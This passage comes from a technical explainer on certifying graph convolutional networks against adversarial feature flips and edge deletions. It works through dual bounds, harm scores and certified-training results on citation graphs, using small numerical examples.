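$$\Phi^{(l)}_{nj} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S^{(l)}_{nj} \le 0, \\[2pt] \hat\Phi^{(l)}_{nj} & \text{if } R^{(l)}_{nj} \ge 0, \\[2pt] \dfrac{S^{(l)}_{nj}}{S^{(l)}_{nj}-R^{(l)}_{nj}}\big[\hat\Phi^{(l)}_{nj}\big]_+ - \Omega^{(l)}_{nj}\big[\hat\Phi^{(l)}_{nj}\big]_- & \text{if the unit is unstable.} \end{cases}$$

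The three cases correspond to the three kinds of ReLU. A unit that is always off passes back zero, one that is always on passes its sensitivity back unchanged, and an unstable one multiplies its sensitivity by the slope of whichever line replaced the ReLU.

The transposed message-passing matrix has no counterpart in the calculation for an image classifier. In the forward pass, the row for the target $t$ in the message-passing matrix collects vectors from the neighbours of $t$. In the backward pass, the transpose spreads the sensitivity of $t$ to those neighbours, and the next step spreads it to their neighbours. A link with a weight of 1/6 passes on a sixth of the sensitivity. If several two-step paths connect a node to the target, their contributions add up. The calculation therefore accounts for an attacker who changes other nodes but never the target.

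Wong and Kolter point out that the pass is almost the same as backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients during training. The two differ at the unstable units, where backpropagation gives a ReLU a slope of 0 or 1, depending on whether it is on for the current input. The dual instead uses a slope that keeps the bound valid for every input the attacker can produce.

The pass through the two-node graph takes only a few lines. With $q = 1$ and $Q = 2$, unit 1 is always on and unit 2 has limits −2 and 2. The target averages the two hidden vectors with weights of 1/2, so at each node the output sensitivities are −1/2 for unit 1 and 1/2 for unit 2. Unit 1 keeps its −1/2. The upper line of unit 2 has slope 1/2, which turns its 1/2 into 1/4. The next averaging step gives each node half of these numbers from itself and half from the other node, so they stay the same. Multiplying by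 the feature weights gives, at both nodes,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{feature 1:} \quad & -\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac14 \cdot (-2) = -2.5, \\
\text{feature 2:} \quad & -\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 = -1, \\
\text{feature 3:} \quad & -\tfrac12 \cdot (-2) + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 = 2.
\end{aligned}$$

### The bound, term by term

The dual of the linear program is to maximise the following function over $\Omega$, $\eta$ and $\rho$:

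$$\begin{aligned}
g \;=\; & -\sum_{n,d} X_{nd}\,\hat\Phi^{(1)}_{nd} \;-\; \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sum_{n,j} \Phi^{(l+1)}_{nj}\, b^{(l)}_j \;+\; \sum_{l=2}^{L-1}\ \sum_{(n,j)\ \text{unstable}} \frac{S^{(l)}_{nj}R^{(l)}_{nj}}{S^{(l)}_{nj}-R^{(l)}_{nj}}\big[\hat\Phi^{(l)}_{nj}\big]_+ \\
& -\; \sum_{n,d}\Psi_{nd} \;-\; q\sum_n \eta_n \;-\; Q\rho .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the relaxed margin of the unedited graph, and the second is the most the attacker can reduce that margin.

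The first sum is the contribution of the features present before any attack. In the example, node $t$ has feature 1 and node $u$ has features 1 and 2, so their sensitivities sum to −2.5 − 2.5 − 1 = −6, which adds 6 to the margin.

The attacker can't change the offsets $b$, but each one shifts a unit's input, which shifts the margin in proportion to the unit's sensitivity. The example's hidden layer has no offsets, and the 0.5 in the example's margin comes from the output layer.

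The last term on the first line is the penalty for unstable units. The upper line of a triangle does not pass through zero, and this term is what remains of its constant part. Since $R$ is negative, the penalty can only lower the bound. Its size is the height of the triangle at zero times the sensitivity of the unit's output. Only units that count against the predicted class incur it, because the lower line $\Omega z$ has no constant part. In the example the triangle has height 1 and the sensitivity is 1/2 at each of two nodes, which makes a total penalty of 1. (The appendix of the 2019 paper prints this term with the sensitivities of the wrong layer. The formula in its main text is right.)

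The first line therefore comes to 6 + 0.5 − 1 = 5.5. This equals the real margin without edits, because $z_2$ starts at its lower limit, where the triangle has no height. In general, the relaxed margin can be lower than the real one even before the attacker edits anything.

### What the attacker can take away

For a fixed $\Omega$, the relaxed margin is linear in the features, so each flip does a fixed amount of damage. That amount is the flip's harm score:

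$$\Delta_{nd} = (1 - X_{nd})\,\big[\hat\Phi^{(1)}_{nd}\big]_+ + X_{nd}\,\big[\hat\Phi^{(1)}_{nd}\big]_- .$$

Adding an absent feature hurts the predicted class if the feature's sensitivity is positive, and removing a present one hurts it if the sensitivity is negative. Every other flip would help the predicted class, so it gets a score of zero.

| Flip | Sensitivity | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove feature 1 from $t$ or $u$ | −2.5 | 2.5 |
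| Add feature 2 to $t$ | −1 | 0 |
| Remove feature 2 from $u$ | −1 | 1 |
| Add feature 3 to $t$ or $u$ | 2 | 2 |

The formula resembles the one for the limits on a hidden unit, which also ranks flips by their gains. Those gains measure a flip's effect on a single unit, while a harm score combines the flip's effects on every unit at every node within reach.

The variables $\rho$ and $\eta$ deal with the budgets, and one can read them as prices. Suppose every flip costs the attacker $\rho$, plus a surcharge $\eta_n$ at node $n$. Neither may be negative. Then

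$$\Psi_{nd} = \max\{\Delta_{nd} - (\eta_n + \rho),\ 0\}$$

is the part of a flip's harm that exceeds its price. An allowed attack makes at most $q$ flips at each node and $Q$ in total, so it can't pay more than $q\sum_n \eta_n + Q\rho$. The harm of each flip is at most its price plus its excess. Adding up over all the flips in the attack,

$$\text{total harm} \;\le\; \sum_{n,d}\Psi_{nd} + q\sum_n \eta_n + Q\rho .$$

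The right-hand side is exactly what the second line of $g$ subtracts, so the bound is valid at any prices.

The bound may still be useless if the dual variables are badly chosen. In the example, setting them all to zero counts every harm score in full, as if there were no budgets. The scores sum to 10, so the bound is 5.5 − 10 = −4.5. With $\rho = 3$, no harm score exceeds $\rho$, and the bound is 5.5 − 6 = −0.5. With $\rho = 2.5$, it is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, which proves that the node is robust.

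Zügner and Günnemann found that the best prices need no search. Sort the harm scores at each node and keep the $q$ largest, calling the smallest of these $o_n$. Pool the survivors from all nodes and sort again. Then

$$\rho = \text{the } Q\text{-th largest score in the pool}, \qquad \eta_n = \max\{0,\ o_n - \rho\}.$$

With these dual variables, the subtracted amount equals the sum of the $Q$ largest scores in the pool. Those $Q$ flips are an allowed attack, and by the inequality above the subtracted amount is never less than the harm of an allowed attack, so no other choice of dual variables gives a tighter bound.

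The surcharge matters when one node has more harmful flips than its local budget permits. Say that node A has scores 5 and 4, node B has a single score of 1, and the budgets are $q = 1$ and $Q = 2$. The pool holds 5 and 1. The formula gives $\rho = 1$, a surcharge of 4 at A and none at B. No flip is worth more than its price, and the subtracted amount is $1 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 1 = 6$, the same as 5 + 1. Without a surcharge, the price would have to stop the attacker from using the 4 as well, and the smallest amount one could subtract is 9. (If the pool has fewer than $Q$ entries, the global budget has no effect and $\rho$ is zero.)

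The second line of $g$ therefore reduces to the sum of the chosen harm scores, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ disappear from the optimisation. In principle, each node could have its own local budget, which would only change how many scores are kept at that node. When edits have different costs, *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* sorts by harm per unit of cost instead.

For comparison, an attacker in Wong and Kolter's image setting can change every pixel by up to ε at once, so the last line of their dual is ε times the sum of the absolute sensitivities and requires no sorting.

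### Choosing Ω

That leaves one number between 0 and 1 for each unstable unit. This number affects only units that count in favour of the predicted class, because the others use their upper line. In the two-node graph, the unstable unit counts against the predicted class, so $\Omega$ has no effect.

Zügner and Günnemann take their default from Wong and Kolter:

$$\Omega^{(l)}_{nj} = \frac{S^{(l)}_{nj}}{S^{(l)}_{nj} - R^{(l)}_{nj}} .$$

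This is the slope of the upper line, so the two lines that can replace the ReLU are parallel. The slope is near 1 when most of the unit's range is positive and near 0 when most of it is negative. The unit now multiplies every sensitivity by the same factor, whatever the sensitivity's sign, so the whole backward pass becomes linear and one set of matrix multiplications can handle all the rival classes together.

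Wong and Kolter also justify the default as the largest slope that adds no extra term to the bound. But the bound in their theorem has no extra term for any slope from 0 to 1, so this argument doesn't favour the default over a larger value.

Any slope in that range is safe because the line $\Omega z$ lies on or below the real ReLU everywhere. With a slope of 1.5, the line would be at 3 when $z = 2$, above the real output of 2, so the "lower" bound could exceed the true margin. A negative slope fails in the same way for negative inputs.

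Safe slopes can still differ in what they prove. Take the single node from the discussion of binary features, with one feature $x$ and hidden inputs $2x - 1$ and $x$, but raise the constant so that the margin is $2h_1 - h_2 + 0.75$. The real margin is 1.75 at $x = 1$ and 0.75 at $x = 0$, so the node is robust. Unit 1 has limits −1 and 1, and its lower line gives the bound

$$2\Omega(2x-1) - x + 0.75 .$$

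The default slope of 1/2 gives the bound $x - 0.25$, which is negative at $x = 0$, so it does not certify the node. With $\Omega = 1/4$, the bound is 0.25 at both values of $x$, which certifies the node.

Finding a better $\Omega$ requires only a simple optimisation, because the sole constraint is that each entry stays between 0 and 1. One can follow the gradient of $g$ uphill, clip any entry that leaves this range, and repeat. Standard deep learning libraries can differentiate through the sorting that selects the largest entries. At the optimum the bound equals the minimum of the linear program, but every step gives a valid bound, so one can stop as soon as it is positive. In the 2019 experiments, the default $\Omega$ certified nearly as much as optimised values did, and Zügner and Günnemann used it for most of their results.

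### Turning the bound into an attack

A bound of −0.2 is not evidence that a node is vulnerable, but the sorting step also yields an attack that can be tested. The flips whose harm scores it subtracted are whole flips and respect both budgets, so they form an allowed attack. Zügner and Günnemann apply those with positive scores to the real features and run the real network, without the triangle relaxation. If the margin is negative, the attack works and serves as a non-robustness certificate. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* later used the same construction as its attack on GCNs.

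Such an attack exists on the two-node graph once the budgets grow to $q = 2$ and $Q = 3$. These larger budgets require new limits. At each node, the attacker can now raise unit 2 by 2 with one change and by 1 with another. The three largest gains across both nodes are 2, 2 and 1, so unit 2's limits become −2 and 3. The old upper line is no longer valid because it caps the output at 2.5 when $z_2 = 3$, where the real output is 3. Unit 1 can now fall to 0 but not below, so it still counts as always on.

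The slope of the new upper line is 3/5. The relaxed margin becomes $z_1 - 0.6z_2 - 0.7$, which is still 5.5 without edits. Removing feature 1 now has a harm score of 2.6, adding feature 3 has 2.2, and removing feature 2 from $u$ still has 1. Two scores survive at each node, and the three largest in the pool are 2.6, 2.6 and 2.2. The bound is

$$5.5 - 2.6 - 2.6 - 2.2 = -1.9 .$$

The dual variables give the same answer. The third-largest score is 2.2, so $\rho = 2.2$ and the per-node dual variables are zero. The budget of three flips contributes 6.6, and the two removals of feature 1 each score 0.4 more than $\rho$, which brings the total to 7.4. Each excess counts only once because a feature can be flipped at most once per node. If the attacker could remove feature 1 from the same node twice, the subtracted amount would be three times 2.6, and the bound would fall to −2.3.

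The chosen flips remove feature 1 from both nodes and add feature 3 to one of them. In the real network this gives $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 2$, and the margin is $0 - 2 + 0.5 = -1.5$. The prediction changes, so the node is not robust at these budgets. An ordinary gradient at the unedited input would have given a worst margin of 0.5 after three flips, because unit 2 is off there and contributes nothing to the gradient.

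The method can also fail to decide whether a node is robust. In the earlier example with $q = 1$ and $Q = 2$, changing the constant in the margin from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers every margin by 1. The bound is then −0.5, and the chosen flips leave a real margin of 0.5. The node is robust, since 0.5 is the true worst case, but neither calculation proves it.

| Budgets and constant | Dual bound | Real margin after the chosen flips | Outcome |
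|---|---|---|---|
| $q=1$, $Q=2$, constant 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Certified |
| $q=2$, $Q=3$, constant 0.5 | −1.9 | −1.5 | Refuted |
| $q=1$, $Q=2$, constant −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided |

The true worst margin lies between the two bounds, so if they are equal, the method has found it exactly. When there are several rival classes, a successful attack toward any one of them is enough to refute robustness.

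### The procedure and its cost

For a target node $t$ and budgets $q$ and $Q$, the whole method is:

1. Cut the matrices down to the neighbourhood of $t$ and compute the limits $R$ and $S$.
2. For each rival class, run the backward pass with the default $\Omega$ and compute the relaxed margin of the unedited graph.
3. Compute the harm scores. Keep the $q$ largest at each node, then the $Q$ largest of those, and subtract their sum from the relaxed margin.
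4. If the result is positive for every rival, return "certified".
5. Otherwise, for each rival without a positive result, apply the chosen flips and run the real network. If the margin against that rival is negative, return "refuted" along with the flips.
6. If no attack succeeds, return "undecided", or improve $\Omega$ and go back to step 3 with the new sensitivities.

Each backward pass multiplies by the same matrices as a forward pass, only transposed. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that bounding one node takes roughly as much computation as running the cut-down network once per class. For a neighbourhood of 30 papers in Cora-ML and a hidden layer of 32 units, the largest multiplication in a backward pass takes $30 \times 32 \times 2879$, or about 2.8 million, elementary products. Repeating it for six rival classes takes about 17 million, which a graphics card handles easily. The pass yields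 a harm score for every feature of every paper, but the method only has to find the largest scores, which doesn't require a full sort.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* reports running times for a version of this procedure that allows different edit costs and uses the default $\Omega$. On an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, training a GCN and certifying it at 100 different budgets took an average of 9.7 minutes on Cora-ML and 14.4 minutes on Citeseer, another citation graph. The version of Cora-ML used there has 2,708 nodes, of which 280 were used for training and validation. Certifying the other 2,428 nodes at every budget produces about 243,000 certificates, which works out to roughly 2.4 milliseconds each, including training time.

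Zügner and Günnemann say that computing the limits is the least efficient part of training with these bounds, because the limits change whenever the weights do. In deeper networks, interval arithmetic also makes the limits looser with every layer. The dual can give tighter limits if the backward pass starts at a single hidden unit, instead of at the difference between two scores, and so bounds that unit. Wong and Kolter compute all their limits this way, one layer after another, and get much tighter limits than interval arithmetic gives. But the calculation needs extra passes for every unstable unit, and they call it "the poorest-scaling aspect of our approach". Zügner and Günnemann left its adaptation to graphs for future work, and their own networks, with one hidden layer, did not need it.

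## How robust were ordinary networks found to be, and does certified training help?

In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann ran their certificate on GCNs that they had trained in the ordinary way, with no attempt to make them robust. They used three graphs of scientific papers, with words as features and citations as links:

| Graph | Papers | Links | Word features | Classes | Local budget $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
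| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,416 | 2,879 | 7 | about 29 |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 3,703 | 6 | about 37 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 5 |

Each network had one hidden layer of 32 units and learned from the labels of 10% of the papers. The results are averages over five random choices of that 10%. The local budget $q$ was always 1% of the number of features, while the global budget $Q$ varied.

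Most of the headline figures are for $Q = 12$, but this test differs between graphs. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, the local budget $q$ is larger than 12, so the attacker may make all twelve flips on one paper. On PubMed, the attacker can make at most five flips per paper, but the vocabulary has only 500 words, so each flip changes a paper's vector more.

At $Q = 12$ the method certified 54% of papers on Cora-ML, 17% on Citeseer and 15% on PubMed. Citeseer's low figure is mostly due to real vulnerability rather than a loose certificate, because the attacks produced by the sorting step changed the label of about two thirds of its papers with no more than 12 word changes within two hops. On Cora-ML the attacks succeeded on about a quarter. Roughly 16% of papers on Citeseer and 21% on Cora-ML were left undecided, and the undecided share never exceeded 30% on any graph at any budget.

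These figures use the default $\Omega$. Compared with optimised values, the default lowered the average largest $Q$ at which a paper could still be certified by 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. Zügner and Günnemann call the difference negligible, which seems generous for PubMed. The average there was 5.82 with the default, so if both figures describe the same networks, optimising would have raised it to about 8.

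### Which papers resist attack

Some papers were much harder to attack than others. On Cora-ML, almost every paper that kept its certificate at budgets of 50 or more had a "pure" neighbourhood, meaning that the network assigned the paper's class to at least 80% of the papers within two hops. This is expected because the network averages over neighbours, so an attacker has to outweigh many papers whose words support the same class. However, purity is based on the network's predictions, which can be wrong even in a pure neighbourhood.

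Papers with a medium number of links were the most robust. When a paper has few links, each neighbour has a large weight in the average, so edits to it do more damage. Having many links gives the attacker more places to edit, which matters because a word can be flipped only once per paper. An attacker confined to one paper soon runs out of the most damaging words and has to use weaker ones, while an attacker who can edit twelve neighbours can add the most damaging word twelve times.

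Labelled papers were also more robust on average than unlabelled ones. Ordinary training seems to reduce robustness as it continues. Zügner and Günnemann found that the worst-case margin fell during training, and the unlabelled papers, which make up 90% of the graph, ended up not robust.

### Training on the worst case

The dual bound is a function of the network's weights, and standard software can differentiate it, including the limits on the hidden units. Certified training uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the worst-case margin rises. Adversarial training instead finds actual attacks on the current network and trains on the attacked inputs, so it may miss the worst case, which the dual bound always covers.

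Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It depends only on the margins. Wong and Kolter's proposal for images was to replace every margin with its lower bound. If $g_k$ is the dual bound on the margin against rival class $k$, this gives the robust cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-g_k}\Big).$$

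No allowed attack can lower a margin below its $g_k$, so none can raise the ordinary cross-entropy above this value. Making this value small therefore keeps the loss small under every allowed attack.

This loss never reaches zero. In the two-node graph with $q = 1$ and $Q = 2$, the bound was 0.5 and there was one rival class, so the loss is 0.47. At a bound of 5 the loss is 0.007, but training can still lower it by raising the bound to 10. The network therefore learns to be nearly certain even under the worst attack, which is more than robustness requires and is harmful when the prediction is wrong.

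Zügner and Günnemann proposed a robust hinge loss instead, which has a target margin $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{M} = \sum_{k \ne y} \max\{0,\; M - g_k\}.$$

The hinge loss is zero once every bound reaches $M$. The training objective also includes the ordinary cross-entropy, computed with the real network rather than the relaxed one. The cross-entropy trains the network to classify, while the hinge loss affects only papers whose worst-case margin is too small.

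This also gives a way to use the unlabelled papers. There the network's own prediction takes the place of the label, and since that prediction may be wrong, the target margin is smaller. The full objective is

$$\sum_{t\ \text{labelled}} \Big[\mathcal{L}_{M_1}(t, y_t) + \text{CE}(t, y_t)\Big] \;+\; \sum_{t\ \text{unlabelled}} \mathcal{L}_{M_2}(t, \hat y_t),$$

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy, $y_t$ the label and $\hat y_t$ the predicted class. The targets were $M_1 = \log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ and $M_2 = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With its bound of 0.5, the target of the two-node graph would incur a hinge loss of 1.7 as a labelled node and none as an unlabelled one.

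Zügner and Günnemann describe these targets as worst-case probabilities of 90% and 60%, which is correct for two classes. Cora-ML has seven classes, so a margin of 2.2 over each of the six rivals guarantees a probability of only 60%, and a margin of 0.41 guarantees only 20%. Both margins still guarantee the predicted label, because it depends only on their signs.

Robust cross-entropy would not work well on unlabelled papers. If training used the network's predicted probabilities as the target, the loss for an uncertain prediction would be lowest when the prediction stayed exactly as uncertain, even if the network could do better. For a very confident prediction, minimizing the loss would require the same confidence under attack, whether or not the prediction was right.

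Training runs in two stages, first on the labelled papers alone until the loss stops falling, and then on all papers, labelled and unlabelled. Each step samples 20 random papers, extracts their two-hop neighbourhoods and recomputes the limits on the hidden units.

### What the training achieved

Zügner and Günnemann trained for $q$ as before and $Q = 12$, and compared four losses:

| Graph | Training loss | Certified at $Q = 12$ | Average largest certified $Q$ | Accuracy, labelled | Accuracy, unlabelled |
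|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Cross-entropy | 17% | 6.77 | 100% | 67% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 58% | 18.62 | 99% | 69% |
| | Hinge, labelled papers | 54% | 15.51 | 99% | 68% |
| | Hinge, all papers | 76% | 18.48 | 99% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Cross-entropy | 54% | 16.36 | 100% | 83% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 77% | 38.58 | 100% | 83% |
| | Hinge, labelled papers | 74% | 32.49 | 100% | 83% |
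| | Hinge, all papers | 91% | 35.58 | 100% | 83% |
| PubMed | Cross-entropy | 15% | 5.82 | 99% | 86% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 62% | 50.68 | 88% | 84% |
| | Hinge, labelled papers | 62% | 48.56 | 90% | 85% |
| | Hinge, all papers | 63% | 47.56 | 90% | 86% |

Certified training produces large gains, and on Citeseer at least part of the gain came from making the network harder to attack, rather than just easier to verify. Attacks had succeeded on about two thirds of the papers in the ordinary network, so at most a third were robust before. After certified training 76% had certificates, so at least 43% of the papers went from vulnerable to robust.

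The best loss depends on the measure. Training with the hinge loss on all papers certifies the most papers at $Q = 12$, but robust cross-entropy has the highest average largest $Q$ on all three graphs. That makes sense, because the hinge loss does not reward robustness beyond its target. Most of the hinge loss's advantage at $Q = 12$ comes from the unlabelled papers, which add 22 points on Citeseer and 17 on Cora-ML, but only one on PubMed.

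Certified training hardly changed accuracy on unlabelled papers. The only visible drop was on PubMed, where accuracy on labelled papers fell from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on PubMed's unlabelled papers stayed at 86%, so the network memorised less without predicting any better. Zügner and Günnemann read the smaller gap between the two accuracies as a hint that the method can improve generalisation, but the gap shrank because accuracy on the labelled papers fell.

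Training for a larger budget lowers accuracy. On Citeseer, raising the budget from $Q = 12$ to $Q = 48$ reduced accuracy from 99% to 87% on labelled papers and from 68% to 66% on unlabelled ones. Of three networks trained for budgets of 12, 24 and 48, each had the most certified papers at its own budget, so the attacker to defend against has to be chosen before training.

On average, 24% of the papers in the Citeseer network had no certificate, so Zügner and Günnemann go too far when they write that an attack of up to 12 flips "cannot do any harm" to the network.

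### Certified but wrong

The certified shares count predictions that can't change, including wrong ones. A network that gave every paper the same label would score 100%.

On Citeseer, weighting the two accuracies in the table by 10% and 90% gives an overall accuracy of about 71%, but 76% of the papers have certificates, so at least 5% are certified but misclassified. The certified accuracy, which counts only papers that are certified and correctly classified, could be anywhere from 47% to 71%. On Cora-ML, the same calculation gives a range of 76% to 85%. The true values are probably towards the upper end if the network tends to misclassify papers that are easy to attack, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

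The experiments were also limited to three citation graphs, each with fewer than 20,000 nodes, and to networks with a single hidden layer, for which the bounds on the hidden units are exact. The attacker could change words but not links.

### Papers the network has already seen

The unlabelled papers were also in the graph during training, which makes possible the memorising that Akhondzadeh and colleagues warned about. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) described the extreme case, a defence that stores the clean graph and uses it in place of any graph received later. Attacks on the known papers then have no effect, but the defence is useless for a new paper.

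Training in practice can drift towards the same solution. Gosch and colleagues, including Zügner and Günnemann, re-examined an earlier adversarial training method for GCNs under attacks on links. They found that most of its reported gain came from self-training, in which one network labels the unlabelled nodes and a second learns from those labels. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness.

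They did not test the 2019 certified training, so it is unclear how much of this applies to it. The hinge loss on all papers does use predicted labels, and it trains on the same clean word vectors that the certificates start from. Unlike self-training, it uses those labels only to encourage a margin. The gain can't come entirely from the unlabelled papers, since both losses that used only labelled papers more than tripled the certified share on Citeseer. The extra 22 points they added are more doubtful. The certificates are sound for the papers they cover, but it is unclear whether a paper added to the graph later would be as likely to get one.

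For attacks on links, Gosch and colleagues ran the fairer test, keeping the test papers out of the graph until training was over. Adversarial training still helped, but the choice of network mattered more. They measured certified accuracy with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many randomly edited copies of the graph and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. On Citeseer, with up to five links removed, the results were:

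| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5% | 16–18% |
| GPRGNN | 46% | 70–71% |

GPRGNN is a graph network that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance, whereas a GCN averages them with fixed weights. Part of the GCN's low score comes from the smoothing itself, because the random edits cut its accuracy from 72% to 38% before any attack.

The choice of attacker also affected what the network learned. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore the links almost completely when trained against an attacker with no local budget. This made it very robust to changes in links, but left little reason to use a graph network. It kept using the links when the attacker had a local budget.

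### Certified training since 2019

Chen and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) report that their verifier for feature attacks gives tighter bounds in less time, and that using it during training further improves the robustness of GCNs.

According to the thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), most proposed defences deal with changes to links, and progress on feature attacks has been limited. The thesis offers GCORN, a training scheme for GCNs that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal so that a layer doesn't amplify small changes in its input. Its theory bounds a network's expected robustness, an average over perturbations. Unlike a certificate for a particular node, a low average risk doesn't rule out an allowed edit that changes the label.

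*AGNNCert* (2025) gives certificates that cover changes to features, links and nodes together. Its method splits the graph into $T$ parts, classifies each one separately and takes a vote, so an attacker who can reach only a few parts can change only a few votes. Training on these parts as well as on the whole graph raised the certified share, especially on large datasets, and barely affected ordinary accuracy. A larger $T$ lets the vote withstand more edits, but each part then contains less of the graph, so accuracy falls even without an attack.

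## How is a prediction certified against removed edges?

The feature certificate assumes that the graph's edges are fixed. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, gave the first certificate for GCNs under changes to the edges themselves. Their method keeps the outer polytope and the ReLU triangles from the feature method but replaces the fast backward pass with a search that solves a series of linear programs.

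### The graphs within reach

In this setting the attacker has already acted. The observed graph may contain links that the attacker inserted, at most $q$ at any node and at most $Q$ in total, and nobody knows which links they are. Deleting the right ones would bring back the clean graph. If $A$ is the observed adjacency matrix, the clean one therefore belongs to

$$\mathcal{A}_{q,Q} = \left\{ A' \le A \;:\; \text{no node loses more than } q \text{ links, and the graph loses at most } Q \right\},$$

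where $A'$ is again a symmetric matrix of zeros and ones. A prediction that stays the same on every graph in this set is also the network's prediction on the clean graph, whichever one that is.

The same certificate also covers an attacker who has done nothing yet and will delete links later. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, describes the method as a certificate for edge deletions. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who adds links to the observed graph. It also doesn't cover one who has already removed a genuine link, because further deletions can't restore the clean graph. According to *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, giving deletions a cost other than 1 requires no new derivation.

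The inserted links may already have influenced the network's weights, which the certificate treats as fixed, whereas future deletions cannot have done so. The certificate proves that this particular network would give the node the same label on the clean graph, but a network trained on the clean graph might give it a different one. Günnemann considers poisoning of the training data the more natural threat when there is no separate test data.

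Cora-ML has about 5.6 links per paper, so even a small local budget of 5 is enough to remove every link from many papers. Such a paper can only be robust if the network would give it the same label from its own words alone.

When $Q = 1$, one can delete each nearby link in turn and run the network, so no polytope is needed. But with 100 nearby links and $Q = 10$, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to delete exactly ten links, before excluding those that exceed the local budget.

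### One deletion changes many weights

Take a target $t$ with neighbours $u$, $v$ and $w$, and let $u$ and $v$ also share a link. Counting self-loops, the degrees of $t$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are 4, 3, 3 and 2. With $q = 1$ and $Q = 2$, the attacker may have inserted any one of the four links, or both $t$–$w$ and $u$–$v$, the only two that have no node in common. This leaves six possible clean graphs. The table shows the target's row of the message-passing matrix in each:

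| Deleted links | $\hat A_{tt}$ | $\hat A_{tu}$ | $\hat A_{tv}$ | $\hat A_{tw}$ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.354 | 1.181 |
| $t$–$u$ | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 1.075 |
| $t$–$v$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.408 | 1.075 |
| $t$–$w$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.000 |
| $u$–$v$ | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 1.311 |
| $t$–$w$ and $u$–$v$ | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0 | 1.150 |

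Deleting $u$–$v$ raises the weights of $u$ and $v$ in the target's average from 0.289 to 0.354, even though it removes none of the target's own links. Deleting a link from $t$ changes every entry in the row. This problem doesn't arise in the feature method, because flipping a word doesn't change any of the weights.

Ranking deletions by the harm each does alone no longer works either, because their effects don't simply add. Deleting $t$–$w$ raises the weight of $u$ by 0.045, and deleting $u$–$v$ raises it by 0.065, but deleting both raises it by 0.120, more than the sum of 0.110.

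One can still cut the graph down to the target's two-hop neighbourhood, since deletions never bring new nodes into it. But edges that lead out of the neighbourhood now matter too, because deleting one lowers the degree of the node at its inner end, which gives that node more weight.

The obvious relaxation would copy what the feature method does with words and let each link have any strength between 0 and 1. The trouble is the normalisation. With fractional links, an entry of the message-passing matrix is

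$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{A'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\sum_k A'_{ik}\right)\left(1+\sum_k A'_{jk}\right)}}\,,$$

and this function is neither convex nor concave. Halfway between the graph without $t$–$u$ and the graph without $t$–$w$, both links have strength 1/2 and the formula gives $\hat A_{tu} = 0.183$, above the average of the two endpoints, 0.167. Halfway between the intact graph and the one without $t$–$v$, it gives 0.309, slightly below the average of 0.311. No set of linear equations can describe a function that bends both ways.

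Some certificates avoid part of the difficulty by changing the network. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, point out that two other methods for uncertain links average with $\tilde D^{-1}(A+I)$, so each weight depends on only one node's degree. A proof about the changed network doesn't carry over to the original GCN unless someone also bounds the difference between the two. Zügner and Günnemann kept the usual normalisation.

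### Optimising over the matrix itself

Zügner and Günnemann get around the normalisation by using the entries of $\hat A$ as the program's real-valued variables, instead of the links. They derive linear constraints on single entries, on rows and on the whole matrix, which keep it close to the matrices that actual deletions can produce.

The entry constraint follows from the degrees. Deletions can't raise a degree, and they can lower it by at most $q$. For two linked nodes,

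$$0 \;\le\; \hat A_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i - q)(d_j - q)}}\,,$$

where the degrees are those of the observed graph, with self-loops.

In the example, $\hat A_{tu}$ can be at most $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 2} = 0.408$. The last row of the table reaches this limit, so the bound is as tight as possible. If $Q$ were 1 instead of 2, the attacker could not lower both degrees without deleting $t$–$u$ itself, and the maximum would be 0.354.

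For $\hat A_{tw}$, the formula gives an upper limit of $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 1} = 0.577$, which is safe but higher than necessary. Node $w$ has only one link, so if that link remains, the degree of $w$ is still 2 and the entry is at most $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 2} = 0.408$. In general, a node at the end of a remaining link has a degree of at least 2. Using this minimum also fixes the formula when $q$ is as large as a node's degree and the expression under the root would be zero or negative. A self-loop can't be removed, so $\hat A_{tt}$ also has a positive lower limit, and in the example $\hat A_{tt}$ lies between 1/4 and 1/3.

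Entry constraints alone admit many matrices that no deletion produces. All four entries in the target's row could be at their upper limits together, for a row sum of 1.56, although the largest sum in the table is 1.311. Adding the constraint

$$\hat A_{tt} + \hat A_{tu} + \hat A_{tv} + \hat A_{tw} \le 1.32$$

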